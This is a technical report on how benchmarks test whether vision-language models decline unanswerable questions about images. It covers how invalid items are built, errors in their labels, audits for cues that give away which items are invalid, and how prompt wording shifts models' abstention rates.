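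Some of the questions are also probably answerable, since strangeness alone doesn't make a question invalid. One asks how the shoe holds the soup without spilling, and a person might sensibly reply that a shoe is hollow and its material can be watertight. "How does Zeus generate electricity?" has an answer within the myth, where the Cyclopes make the thunderbolts and Zeus only throws them. Asked what the mechanical horse consumes, a person could reasonably guess fuel or electricity. Another question is which would be more real if Mickey Mouse met his first black-and-white version, and an opinion would be a fair response.

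When the answer options are included, many of the questions are better described as having no correct option. A model that classifies the shoe as watertight should then answer "None of these", but the prompt offered only phrases expressing uncertainty or impossibility.

Saadat and colleagues asked for a one-line justification with each answer and sorted the justifications from cases where a model failed to abstain into five categories. One category is denial of the premise, with examples such as "Goldfish do not have dreams that can be decoded". These responses rejected the question in words but did not abstain by returning 5, so they counted as answers. Saadat and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were, so the abstention rates understate by an unknown amount how often the models detected a problem.

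### Replies that should pass

A grader can avoid this by writing down each question's fault and the acceptable replies before testing any model. If a question has two faults, a reply that identifies either should pass.

| Kind | Example | Ideal reply | Should also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-visual question | What is the capital of Argentina? | "Buenos Aires, though the picture doesn't show that." | The correct answer alone, or a remark that the question is not about the image |
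| False premise, object | What colour is the horse? (no horse) | "There is no horse in the picture." | "Does not apply" |
| False premise, attribute | Why is the ground wet? (dry ground) | "The ground is not wet." | "It looks dry to me." |
| False premise, relation | Which woman is punching the man? (nobody is) | "No one is punching the man." | "None of them." |
| Category mistake | What did the rug eat for lunch? | "Rugs don't eat." | "That question doesn't make sense." |
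| Insufficient evidence | What is the room number? (door hides the sign) | "The door is hiding the number." | "I can't tell from this picture", or a labelled guess based on a visible clue |
| Several equally good answers | What is on the white cabinet? (several cabinets) | The contents of each if there are two or three, otherwise "Which cabinet?" | Listing or asking in borderline cases |
| No correct option | What colour is the horse? (brown; options black, white, grey) | "None of these. It is brown." | "None of these", or "brown" |
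| Missing or blank image | What colour is the horse? (no image arrives) | "I didn't receive a picture. Could you send it again?" | "I can't answer without the picture." |
| Wrong image | What colour is the horse? (photograph of a baseball game) | "This picture shows a baseball game, with no horse. Is it the right one?" | "There is no horse in the picture." |

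## Writing invalid questions and confirming that they have no answer

Most benchmark builders create invalid questions by taking a valid question from an existing dataset and changing the image, the wording, the options or the evidence until the answer no longer holds. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) chose this approach for *UNK-VQA* because people asked to invent unanswerable questions tend to ask about something irrelevant to the image, which is easy to detect. The approach also pairs each invalid question with a valid one. However, the changed question may still be answerable.

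### Changing the image or the wording

The easiest method is to pair a question with a different photograph. If the photograph is chosen at random, the mismatch is usually obvious, as when Ray and colleagues' method paired a question about a fork with a photograph of baseball. A photograph similar to the original makes a harder test, but it is more likely to contain the object the question asks about.

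Guo and colleagues tried to find photographs that were similar but lacked the relevant object. They started from the balanced VQA dataset of Goyal and colleagues and left out yes/no questions, as Kafle and Kanan had. For each remaining question, their program used CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to find the 50 photographs most like the original. It then detected the objects in each candidate and preferred those with a low overlap score:

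overlap = α × (objects shared with the original ÷ objects in the candidate) + (nouns from the question or answer found in the candidate ÷ objects in the candidate)

The first term, weighted by α, penalizes any resemblance in objects, so it works partly against the search for similar photographs. The second term penalizes photographs that might still answer the question.

They also edited photographs, painting the relevant object black or covering it with a patch copied from elsewhere in the picture, such as the floor. A copied patch is less conspicuous than a black shape, which signals to the model that something is missing.

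Two further methods changed the question, either by replacing a noun with a word of related meaning, such as "tunnel" for "bridge", or by adding or removing a negation. Because clumsy wording could reveal which questions were invalid, a language model filtered out those that had become much less probable than the original. Negation is the weaker method, because a question like "What is not on the table?" has countless correct answers, including "an elephant".

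More than 4,000 crowd workers judged the results, with at least three workers per item and a majority vote. They found many items answerable. The original answer was still correct for 35.7% of these, and for another 43.6% the workers chose the answer that a VQA model had given after the change. Guo and colleagues kept both answerable and unanswerable items in the final set of 10,000, so a model cannot do well by abstaining on every edited picture. The type of edit can still help a model, since painting over the object made questions unanswerable more often than the other methods did.

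Workers who called a question unanswerable most often said it was unclear. Some of the dataset therefore probably tests whether a model flags confusing wording rather than whether it detects that a clear question does not fit the picture. Models of the time did poorly regardless. When asked whether each of 100 questions was answerable, OpenAI's GPT-4V was right 58% of the time.

### Changing the options

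In multiple-choice tests, a builder can leave the image and question alone and change only the options. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built the MM-UPD benchmark from MMBench, a general test of vision-language models. After removing questions that a model could answer from the text alone, they produced three kinds of invalid item:

- **Absent answer:** they deleted the correct option (820 items).
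- **Incompatible options:** they substituted the options from another question (919 items).
- **Incompatible image:** they paired the question with another image (356 items).

All three kinds needed checking by hand. Deleting the option "friends" from a question about how people are related could leave "colleagues", which might also be right. A random option such as "happiness" could pass as a caption. The third kind is the smallest partly because some questions suit almost any image. These include counting questions and questions about someone's profession, which "photographer" could answer for any well-taken picture.

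Each invalid item has a valid twin, and a model gets credit for the pair only if it answers the twin correctly and declines the invalid version. Naming the deleted answer also counts as correct, which is sensible because it shows the model knew the answer. For five of the 22 models, the table gives the percentage of pairs each got right, first with no mention of declining and then with an extra option such as "None of the above". The second column gives accuracy on the valid twins of the absent-answer items under MMBench's original prompt.

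| Model | Valid only | Absent answer | + option | Incompatible options | + option | Incompatible image | + option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 56.2 |
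| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 5.5 | 37.0 | 2.5 | 50.6 |

InternVL2-40B had the highest accuracy on valid questions of all 22 models but trailed GPT-4o on every other measure. When Miyai and colleagues instead added an instruction to choose "None of the above" if all the options were wrong, or the equivalent for a mismatched image, InternVL2-40B led on all three kinds of unanswerable question, with 67.9%, 75.7% and 80.6%. It evidently could detect many of these problems but seldom did so without the instruction.

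With the extra option available, every model in the table scored lower on items with absent answers than on items with incompatible options. When the answer is absent, the remaining options are still relevant to the question, so the model has to work out the answer to tell that it is missing. Unrelated options can often be ruled out without the picture.

### Damaging the evidence

A benchmark builder can create cases of insufficient evidence by identifying the part of an image that contains the answer and then damaging it. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, did this for MM-AQA, a benchmark of 1,137 valid and 942 invalid items. It draws on science questions from MMMU and on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

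For the science questions, a language model judged whether the image was decorative, partly useful, essential or the only source of information. The program damaged the image only if it was essential or the only source, since a question with a decorative image can be answered without it. Otherwise, the program changed the question's wording. For documents, keywords in the question determined the preferred method. For example, the program usually altered numbers if the question contained "how many" and changed the date if it mentioned a year.

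The 22 transformations, 13 for science and 9 for documents, fall into eight families. The risks in the last column are this report's assessment of the methods and do not come from the study.

| Family | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing visual information | Crop away half the picture | The relevant half may survive |
| Occlusion | Darken or heavily blur the picture | A model may decline every poor picture |
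| Unanswerable wording | Ask about an object that isn't there | Strange wording may give it away |
| Ambiguous wording | Allow two conventions with different results | Giving both results is a good reply |
| Removed evidence | Hide half the relevant pages and crop the rest | The gap is obvious |
| Corrupted evidence | Change numbers or merge columns of a table | The new numbers may support a new answer |
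| Contradiction | Add a note that conflicts with the document | The original evidence is still there |
| Impossible inference | Ask about a year outside the document | A labelled estimate may be reasonable |

Corrupting a page to make a question unanswerable is risky because the model is given only the altered version. If a figure in a table is changed from 30 to 40, nothing on the page shows that 40 is false, so the question is still valid, with 40 as its answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues also erased random words, which at least makes the damage visible.

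The contradictory notes raise a similar problem because they leave the document intact, so a careful reader might give the document's answer and mention the conflict. In a detailed breakdown of one model's results, the model abstained much less often for contradictions than for removed evidence, and some of that gap may come from the choice of correct answer.

Rewriting can also change too much. One original question gives all the measurements needed to work out how fast the foot of a sliding ladder moves. The invalid version adds a telescoping section, an equipment log and a second image. It is more than twice as long, although the method was supposed to limit rewritten questions to 120% of the original length. If a model answers the original but declines to answer the invalid version, the reason could be the missing information or the confusing text.

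### Valid twins and families of four

The TDIUC results showed why a model that refuses an invalid question should also be tested on a valid version of it. A model that declines to name the color of a horse when the field is empty should still answer "brown" when the same field contains a brown horse.

The twins should differ only in what makes one of them invalid. If the invalid twin's picture is covered in black rectangles and the valid twin's is clean, a model can succeed by declining to answer whenever it sees rectangles. A better valid twin has equally large rectangles over parts of the picture that aren't needed to answer the question.

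Tripathi avoided editing marks in *VB* by photographing real scenes twice, for example before and after moving an object that blocked the view. The camera and lighting stayed the same unless they were being tested. Each of the 100 families has two photographs and two yes/no questions, such as whether a sign is readable and whether it is unreadable, which gives four combinations. In the main test the answers are no, yes, yes, no, so changing either the question or the photograph reverses the answer, and changing both restores it.

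*VB* found that six of nine models did better with a changed question than with a changed photograph. In families where Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first cell right, it got 87.1% of the changed questions right but only 65.9% of the changed photographs. This difference is visible only when the text and image are changed separately.

However, the main score leaves out the fourth cell, so two of the remaining three answers are "yes". A program that always answered "yes" with full confidence would score 0.667 on the accuracy measure, which makes up 70% of the total. Six of the nine models scored less than that. The other measures would penalize such a program, but including all four cells would remove most of its advantage. None of the three cells has "abstain" as its correct answer, so *VB* mainly tests whether models know what is visible.

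The same design can test abstention if the changes affect whether the question is valid. The following family needs two photographs of the same gate:

| | Photograph A: a brown horse | Photograph B: a black cow |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the horse? | Valid: "Brown." | Invalid: "There is no horse." |
| What colour is the cow? | Invalid: "There is no cow." | Valid: "Black." |

Each of the two questions is valid for one photograph and invalid for the other, and each photograph has one valid and one invalid question. A model that always answers can get at most two of the four question-photograph pairs right, and so can a model that always declines. Seeing only the question or only the photograph does not help a model judge which pairs are invalid, so it has to compare the two to get all four right.

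A question family that tests insufficient evidence could use two photographs of an office door with a room number and a nameplate. The same card covers the number in one photograph and the name in the other. Asking for both the number and the name in each photograph gives four image-question pairs, two of them invalid. Both invalid pairs have the same fault, which is that the card hides the answer, and the card appears in all four pairs.

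Taking new photographs is slow and limits the variety of scenes. All of Tripathi's photographs, for example, come from a university campus and the surrounding streets. Searching existing collections for matching photographs gives more variety but less control over other differences.

### Absent objects that are present

The cow photograph works only if no horse appears anywhere in it, including the background. Dataset builders who use existing photographs often rely on object annotations to check this, as Kafle and Kanan did for TDIUC, but those annotations contain mistakes.

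In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured how often this happens in POPE, a widely used test that asks whether particular objects appear in 500 COCO photographs. For questions whose answer is "no", POPE chooses unannotated objects in three ways: at random, by how common they are in the dataset, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. Two people checked the labels and agreed on each decision, marking unclear cases "ambiguous".

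| How POPE chose the "absent" object | Actually present | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Common in the dataset | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Often appears with objects in the picture | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Labels marking an object as absent are least reliable for the plausible objects that make the hardest questions. The original annotators had missed people behind glass and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Labels were even less reliable for the paired valid questions, where 9.3% of the objects labelled as present were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous.

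Even a low rate of label errors matters when models make few mistakes. *DASH* (2025) reports that PaliGemma answered "yes" to only 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. A label error rate of 1.7% means about 77 wrong labels, enough to account for more than half of those apparent mistakes. A recheck of the 137 found many label problems. Correcting the labels across the full test moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth out of 17 models on POPE's main score.

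A different problem is that one COCO annotation may cover a whole group of objects in a dense scene, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains. This matters less for questions about absent objects, because the annotation still records that the objects are there, but it can give a valid counting question the wrong answer.

### Checking by models and by people

MM-AQA used models to check for items that had stayed answerable. It first discarded items that a model answered with medium or high confidence. Two models then assessed each remaining item without access to the original. If both labeled it unanswerable, it went into the benchmark. If both answered it with a justification, the program tried a different or stronger change, up to five times. Disagreements went to a person. Madhusudhan and colleagues discarded 12% of the science items and 17% of the document items.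 The highest rejection rate, 22%, was for corrupted evidence, where small changes to numbers often left the answer recoverable.

They acknowledge that the checking models came from the same family as models they later tested. This could distort the results in two ways. If both checkers miss a readable detail, an answerable question enters the benchmark as invalid, and a related model with the same weakness gets credit for declining to answer it. If both checkers confidently invent answers, invalid questions may be discarded, which removes the items that related models would fail.

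Three human experts separately checked 400 items, with the majority deciding. The paper gives two figures for the share of accepted invalid items they confirmed, 100% and 98%. At 98%, about 19 of the benchmark's 942 invalid items would be answerable. The experts also agreed with about 96% of the checking models' "answerable" judgements, so the models probably did not discard many good invalid items. But the experts' disagreements were used only to remove more items, not to restore any, so the check could not recover good items the models had discarded.

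No people took the test itself, so Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated how human experts would do. They put the experts' score at about 0.83 on the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for random abstention. They assumed that experts would answer 78.9% of the valid science questions and 90% of the valid document questions correctly, never decline a valid question, and decline 98.5% of the invalid ones. These assumptions give scores of 0.784 for science and 0.884 for documents, which average 0.834.

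The estimated human score of 0.83 falls short of 1 mainly because of wrong answers to valid questions, so it depends as much on knowledge of science as on judgement about when to abstain. The figure of 98.5% for unanswerable questions is also optimistic. People made errors on about 10.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and with that error rate the same formula gives about 0.77. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that their damaged images are easier to recognize, which is plausible for a blacked-out page but less so for an ambiguous physics question. The best model averaged 0.344, so a large gap would remain even at 0.77, but 0.83 should not be treated as a measured human score.

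### A practical protocol

Majority voting suits many labelling tasks better than this one. If two people see no horse and a third points to one behind the fence, the third is right. A single answer that the picture supports is enough to show that a question is valid, however many people missed it. A builder can allow for this as follows:

1. Give each item to at least three people who did not write it, mixed with valid twins and without the intended label. Include a specialist if the question needs one.
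2. Ask them to try to answer before judging whether an answer exists. If they decline, ask for the reason, and if they answer, ask them to point to the evidence.
3. Re-examine every item for which anyone gives a supported answer. Correct the label if the answer holds up.
4. Label the item "disputed" if people still disagree after discussion. Leave disputed items out of the main score but publish them with the reasons.
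5. Report agreement before discussion separately for each kind of invalid question, along with the number of disputed items.
6. After testing models, recheck the invalid items that several models answered in the same way, along with a random sample of the rest.

Separate agreement figures matter because Jang and Kim found that people agree much less about ambiguous questions than about clear ones. Raw agreement can also mislead. If two people each call 90% of the items invalid at random, they will agree on about 82% of them, so a builder should also report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

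The random sample in the last step prevents the bias that comes from rechecking only the apparent failures, which can raise a model's score but never lower it. Such a recheck misses the answerable questions that the model got credit for declining. Even if a check of 200 random items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

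## Checking that invalid questions cannot be spotted without the image

Making a question invalid often leaves a trace. Replacing a noun can produce an odd phrase, deleting the correct option shortens the list, and hiding the evidence leaves a blank patch in the picture. If these traces appear mainly in invalid items, a system can decline those items without comparing the question with the image, and its replies will look the same as those of a system that did. The text-only QUES model got nearly all of TDIUC's absurd questions right this way.

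Checking items one at a time does not reveal this problem because such patterns are visible only across a whole dataset, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out. For example, a question with three options looks normal until someone notices that nearly every valid question has four. The usual check is to train a classifier on only part of the input and see whether it can predict which items are invalid.

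### An audit of three benchmarks

He and Chen ran this check on UNK-VQA, MM-UPD and a third benchmark, TUBench, before applying it to their own new benchmark, VAD-R. They fed each item to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. This hidden state is a list of numbers that represents the input just before the model replies. The model's weights did not change during the audit. In the question-only condition, the model received the question and any answer options, and in the image-only condition it received only the image.

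He and Chen then trained a small two-layer neural network to predict from these numbers whether each item was valid. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on four fifths of the items and predicts the rest, repeating until every item has a prediction. They kept related items in the same fold so that the classifier could not succeed by memorizing them during training. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

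| Benchmark | Question only, overall | Question only, highest subclass | Image only, overall | Image only, highest subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.04% | 61.46% | 52.59% | 58.09% |
| MM-UPD | 90.17% | 99.84% | 54.37% | 74.71% |
| TUBench | 68.71% | 77.93% | 60.88% | 99.67% |
| VAD-R | 48.22% | 50.00% | 47.56% | 48.81% |

The accuracy expected by chance depends on the share of invalid items. In the question-only audit of UNK-VQA, 54.3% of the items were invalid, so a program that called everything invalid would have slightly beaten the classifier. The 61.46% in the next column is also just the share of invalid items in that subclass. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on valid items and the accuracy on invalid ones, corrects for this imbalance. It was 50.02% for the UNK-VQA questions overall.

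Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, got a similar result on 10,000 UNK-VQA items with a different frozen model, InstructBLIP. Using question features alone, their classifier reached an AUROC of 51.1%. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random valid item above a random invalid one, so chance is 50%. Guo and colleagues' precautions, such as filtering out clumsy wording, probably helped.

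The UNK-VQA results are less reassuring for pictures with the relevant object painted over. On these, He and Chen's image-only classifier had an AUROC of 64.89% but a balanced accuracy of 46.45%. This subclass would be worth auditing again, because the two figures are hard to reconcile and it had only 207 items.

### How the giveaways arose

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBench*, assembled 2,354 questions in four subsets, each with its own way of producing invalid questions:

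- **Code (480 questions):** annotators wrote yes/no questions about screenshots of short programs. They made some outputs impossible to determine by adding a random function, omitting a variable's starting value or cutting lines short.
- **Photographs (500):** annotators wrote yes/no questions about crowded COCO scenes. For the invalid ones they mostly followed Davis's categories, such as details that are hidden or outside the frame.
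- **Geometry (974):** they deleted a necessary condition from an existing question and kept the diagram.
- **Tables (400):** they kept an existing question and its options but covered a cell needed for the answer.

He and Chen's results for these subsets and for the three kinds of item in MM-UPD show where the cues are.

| Subclass | What makes the item invalid | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
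| TUBench, code | Uncertain or incomplete code | 57.29% | 61.88% |
| TUBench, photographs | A newly written question | 77.93% | 50.13% |
| TUBench, geometry | A condition missing from the question | 77.24% | 50.00% |
| TUBench, tables | A covered cell | 50.00% | 99.67% |
| MM-UPD, absent answer | The correct option removed | 99.84% | 57.40% |
| MM-UPD, incompatible options | Options from another question | 98.10% | 50.00% |
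| MM-UPD, incompatible image | Another image | 50.01% | 74.71% |

Apart from the code questions, the cue is always in the part that the builders changed. In the tables subset, the valid and invalid twins have the same question. A classifier that sees only the question gives both twins the same prediction, so it gets one right and one wrong. But the invalid twin's picture has a covered cell and the valid twin's does not, so a classifier that sees only the picture is almost always right. The geometry questions have the opposite problem, because the diagram is the same and the invalid question is missing a condition. (The 57.40% for absent answers is no better than chance, since 57.4% of those items were valid.)

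In the photographs subset, the cue probably comes from the topics people choose when writing unanswerable questions. One valid question is "Are there at least two windows in the room?", while invalid ones include whether a ceremony celebrates the opening of a new school and whether a street sign lights up at night. The invalid questions sound hard to answer from a photograph even before anyone looks at it.

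In MM-UPD's questions with incompatible options, a reader can see the fault without the picture, for example when a question about colour comes with a list of professions. The label is correct, but the item does not test vision. In the questions with absent answers, the cue is an unintended result of deleting an option, which shortens the list. List length would explain 99.84% only if nearly all the valid questions had lists of the same length, so the deletion may have left other traces too.

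The paired scoring that Miyai and colleagues used with MM-UPD only partly guards against models that spot invalid questions without using the image. A model must also answer the valid question in each pair correctly, so a program that never sees the image would do badly. But a system could still get credit for the pair by using the image to answer the valid question and the length of the option list to decline the invalid one.

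### Whether models use the cue

He and Chen's classifier learned from labelled items, which a vision-language model normally does not have when tested. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a classifier's success with only part of the input is evidence that a cue exists, but not that other models rely on it.

TUBench tests this directly with three versions of 168 table questions: one with the original table, one with an irrelevant cell covered and one with a necessary cell covered. The commercial models tested did about as well with an irrelevant cell covered as with the original table, so they were not declining every question about a table with a covered cell. TUBench concludes that covering cells did not give models a shortcut for spotting unanswerable questions.

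That conclusion is reasonable for those models, but it may not hold for a model trained on similar items. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 questions produced from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. These were ordinary valid questions, but a model trained to decline questions about tables with covered cells could similarly learn to decide which ones to decline without using the image.

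### How He and Chen built VAD-R

VAD-R, short for Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales, uses unedited photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. This avoids blank patches and other editing marks. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote valid and invalid questions about the photographs, with an explanation for each. It belongs to the same family as the model in the audit but is much larger. An initial quality check left 30,386 candidates.

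He and Chen then trained a question-only classifier on part of this pool and scored each candidate by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high loss means the wording did not lead the classifier to the right label. They aimed to keep the third of candidates with the highest loss, using separate cut-offs for valid and invalid questions in each of four visual skills. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them invalid.

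Next, Qwen3.6-27B checked each invalid candidate against its photograph and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. Only 926 candidates scored at least 0.8, and He and Chen paired these with 926 valid questions. They divided the 1,852 items into 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing. About 44% of the questions involve counting, 28% visual attributes, 14% position and 14% text or symbols.

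Each invalid question has one or more labels for what is missing:

| Evidence gap | Questions | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or low in resolution | 485 | 52.4% |
| Hidden or not visible | 410 | 44.3% |
| Cropped or out of frame | 106 | 11.4% |
| Unreadable text | 103 | 11.1% |
| Not present | 88 | 9.5% |
| Needs outside or non-visual information | 16 | 1.7% |

VAD-R is therefore mainly a test of insufficient evidence, with few false premises of the kind in TDIUC.

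He and Chen repeated their audit on the 300 test questions with newly trained classifiers, whose accuracy was close to chance from either the question alone (48.22%) or the image alone (47.56%). A human expert also checked 100 test questions and found 93 correct, 6 incorrect and 1 borderline. With a sample of this size, the true proportion correct could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

### What the filter may have missed

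The near-chance result is encouraging, but the audit was small. Each classifier was trained on only about 240 questions, which is enough to detect something as obvious as a covered cell but perhaps not a subtle pattern in the wording. He and Chen could have strengthened the test by training on the 1,226 training questions and testing on the 300 test questions.

Filtering by high loss can also create a new cue. Suppose the first classifier learned that "exactly" usually appears in invalid questions. The filter would then tend to keep valid questions that contain "exactly" and invalid ones that do not, so the word could become a sign that a question is valid. Retraining before the second audit was important because a new classifier can learn this reversed rule.

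Filtering against one classifier may also leave cues that another can find. Brown and colleagues compared a fine-tuned language model with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used hand-made features, and the two selected largely different questions for removal. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of weaker classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, then solved it easily. AFLite, the filtering method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), removes the easiest items in each of several rounds, whereas He and Chen describe a single pass.

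Some cues appear only when a system has both inputs. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence in a pair. Only the two words together revealed the label, so a classifier with one sentence could only guess, while a classifier with both could be perfect. In VQA, the clash between an indoor question and an outdoor photograph can be such a cue. When He and colleagues replaced the photographs for 50 invalid questions from TUBench's photographs subset with random ones, GPT-4o's accuracy at recognizing the questions as invalid rose from 60% to 98%. A model needs the image to notice that the topics differ, but it does not need to look for the particular object in the question.

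The filter may also have made VAD-R less representative of what people ask. Some questions, such as what a stranger is thinking, can be recognized as unanswerable from their wording alone, and the filter tends to remove them. In VizWiz, a blurred photograph often signaled that a question had no answer, because blur is a common reason for failure in real use. A set without such cues is better for testing whether a system compares the question with the image, but worse for estimating how often it will respond properly to real users.

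The high-loss filter also tends to select mislabelled questions, because if the writing model wrongly labels a valid question invalid, the classifier will often predict that it is valid. This may partly explain why Qwen3.6-27B rejected 77% of the invalid candidates. He and Chen describe that check only for invalid candidates, so questions wrongly labelled valid could have stayed in.

The writer, the filter and the checker are all Qwen models, as are four of the eight open models that He and Chen tested. One of those four, Qwen3.6-27B, had the highest accuracy of all the models when asked directly whether each question was answerable. This may reflect real ability, but the invalid half of the test contains only questions that Qwen3.6-27B had already judged invalid. The human check reduces these concerns but cannot rule them out, because it consisted of one person looking at 100 questions.

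### An audit procedure

A benchmark builder can combine the useful parts of these methods as follows:

1. **Balance the roles.** Use each question and each image equally often in valid and invalid items, as in the families of four described earlier. Matching only the questions can move the cue into the images, as it did in TUBench's tables.
2. **Train text-only and image-only baselines.** Give the text-only baseline the answer options as well. Use at least two kinds of classifier, since each may find different cues.
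3. **Keep related items in the same fold.** If a question's valid version is in the training data and its invalid version is in the test data, a text-only classifier may learn the wrong label and score below chance, which can hide a cue elsewhere in the wording.
4. **Train a classifier on both inputs.** If it also fails, the labels may be unreliable or the features too weak to reveal a cue. On UNK-VQA, no signal that Kim, Song and Lim tried had an AUROC above 54.3%, even with both inputs. On VAD-R's development questions, classifiers with both inputs scored about 92% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to valid and invalid items. Use the same amount of training data for every classifier so that the results are comparable.
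5. **Report results by subclass.** Give balanced accuracy and AUROC for each. MM-UPD's overall image-only accuracy of 54.37% conceals the 74.71% for incompatible images.
6. **Set a threshold in advance.** He and Chen highlight accuracies above 60%, which is a sensible limit for both balanced accuracy and AUROC. Revise or remove any subclass in which either single-input baseline reaches it. Treat a subclass with fewer than about 100 items as undecided, because chance performance on 100 items can easily range from 40% to 60%.
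7. **Repeat the audit after filtering.** Train new classifiers, and compare the filtered set with one that has lost the same number of items at random. Brown and colleagues used this control to show that their filtering of VSI-Bench did more than shrink the test.
8. **Put any remaining cue into valid items.** Covering irrelevant cells, for example, shows whether the models under test decline because of the cue.

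Under the threshold in step 6, every subclass of MM-UPD and TUBench would need revision. UNK-VQA would pass except for the pictures with painted-over objects, whose AUROC would fail the threshold. VAD-R would pass as a whole, but counting is the only one of its four visual skills with enough test questions to pass separately.

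## Wording the prompt and classifying the reply

The wording of a prompt can change the results greatly, even when the questions contain no giveaway cues. VAD-R's test set has 63 counting questions that cannot be answered from the photographs. When He and Chen gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, each photograph and question with no other instruction, it declined to answer one of the 63. When they asked it whether a viewer could answer the question from the image, it answered "no" for all 63 and still answered "yes" for 56 of the 63 valid counting questions.

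The model looks very poor at noticing missing evidence in the first result and excellent at it in the second. Both results are accurate, but the first measures what the model does unprompted, while the second measures what it can judge when asked. A tester has to choose which of these to measure and, if the model can reply freely, decide which replies count as declining to answer.

### Five ways of asking

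| Way of asking | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What colour is the horse?" | What the model does unprompted |
| "Unanswerable" option | The same question with the options "brown", "black", "white" and "cannot tell" | Whether the model prefers declining to the listed answers |
| Instruction to abstain | "If you are unsure, say that you don't know." | Whether the model can decide when to decline while also trying to answer |
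| Separate question | "Can a viewer answer this from the image?" | What the model can judge when that is its only task |
| Confidence rating | "Rate your confidence from 1 to 5." | Whether the model is less confident in its answers to invalid questions |

The open question is closest to ordinary use, since people seldom warn a system that their question may have no answer. The other four contain a hint that something may be wrong, so a good score on them does not show that a model would decline without the hint.

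An "unanswerable" option makes replies easy to score, but models may not use it well. He and Chen ran UNK-VQA with three candidate answers and an "unanswerable" option. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, chose correctly 18.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, although replies that the scoring program could not parse counted as wrong. Fixed options also prevent a model from explaining its answer. In VisionTrap, some models rejected the premise in their justification but still picked a wrong option.

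Confidence ratings need a cut-off below which an answer counts as a refusal. They also don't reliably separate unanswerable questions from valid but hard ones, because a model may give a low rating to either.

### The same questions asked two ways

On VAD-R's 300 test items, He and Chen compared the open question with the separate question. The separate question was "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?", and the model could reply only "yes" or "no". The table gives percentages for five of the 11 models and the averages for each group.

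| Model | Invalid: declined, open question | Invalid: "no", separate question | Valid: answered, open question | Valid: "yes", separate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 100.0 | 74.2 |
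| Average of 8 open models | 11.4 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 68.4 |

Every model rejected far more invalid questions when asked to judge them, but most models also rejected many valid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest score on invalid questions but would have rejected 62% of the valid ones, so much of its improvement came from answering "no" more often. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8-27B distinguished valid from invalid questions much better. The closed models' average of 94.9% doesn't show this difference. All three are small, cheap models, so their results may not carry over to their makers' strongest systems.

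The word "reliably" probably accounts for some of the false rejections. A person might be fairly sure that a photograph shows seven birds and still hesitate to say that a viewer could count them reliably. Saying "no" also carries no penalty here, because the model does not have to forgo an answer.

The comparison is also weaker because the two conditions used different scoring. A "yes" or "no" needs no interpretation, but for the open question another model, Qwen3.6-27B, classified each reply by whether it refused because the image lacked evidence. It may have missed some replies that corrected a premise without refusing outright. Such misses are unlikely to explain gaps of 67 and 79 points, since fewer than a tenth of VAD-R's invalid questions are about something absent. Signals inside two of the open models also distinguished valid from invalid questions before the models replied to the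 open question.

The gap varied with the subject of the question. Each of the 11 models declined less than 13% of the invalid counting questions unprompted, but the four Qwen models declined 67% to 71% of those about position.

A tester can also combine the two tasks. In their prompt, He and Chen instruct the model to judge first whether the evidence is sufficient, and then either to answer or to explain why it cannot. This is closer to what a product could use, because the judgement affects the reply.

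### Warnings, ratings and a second model

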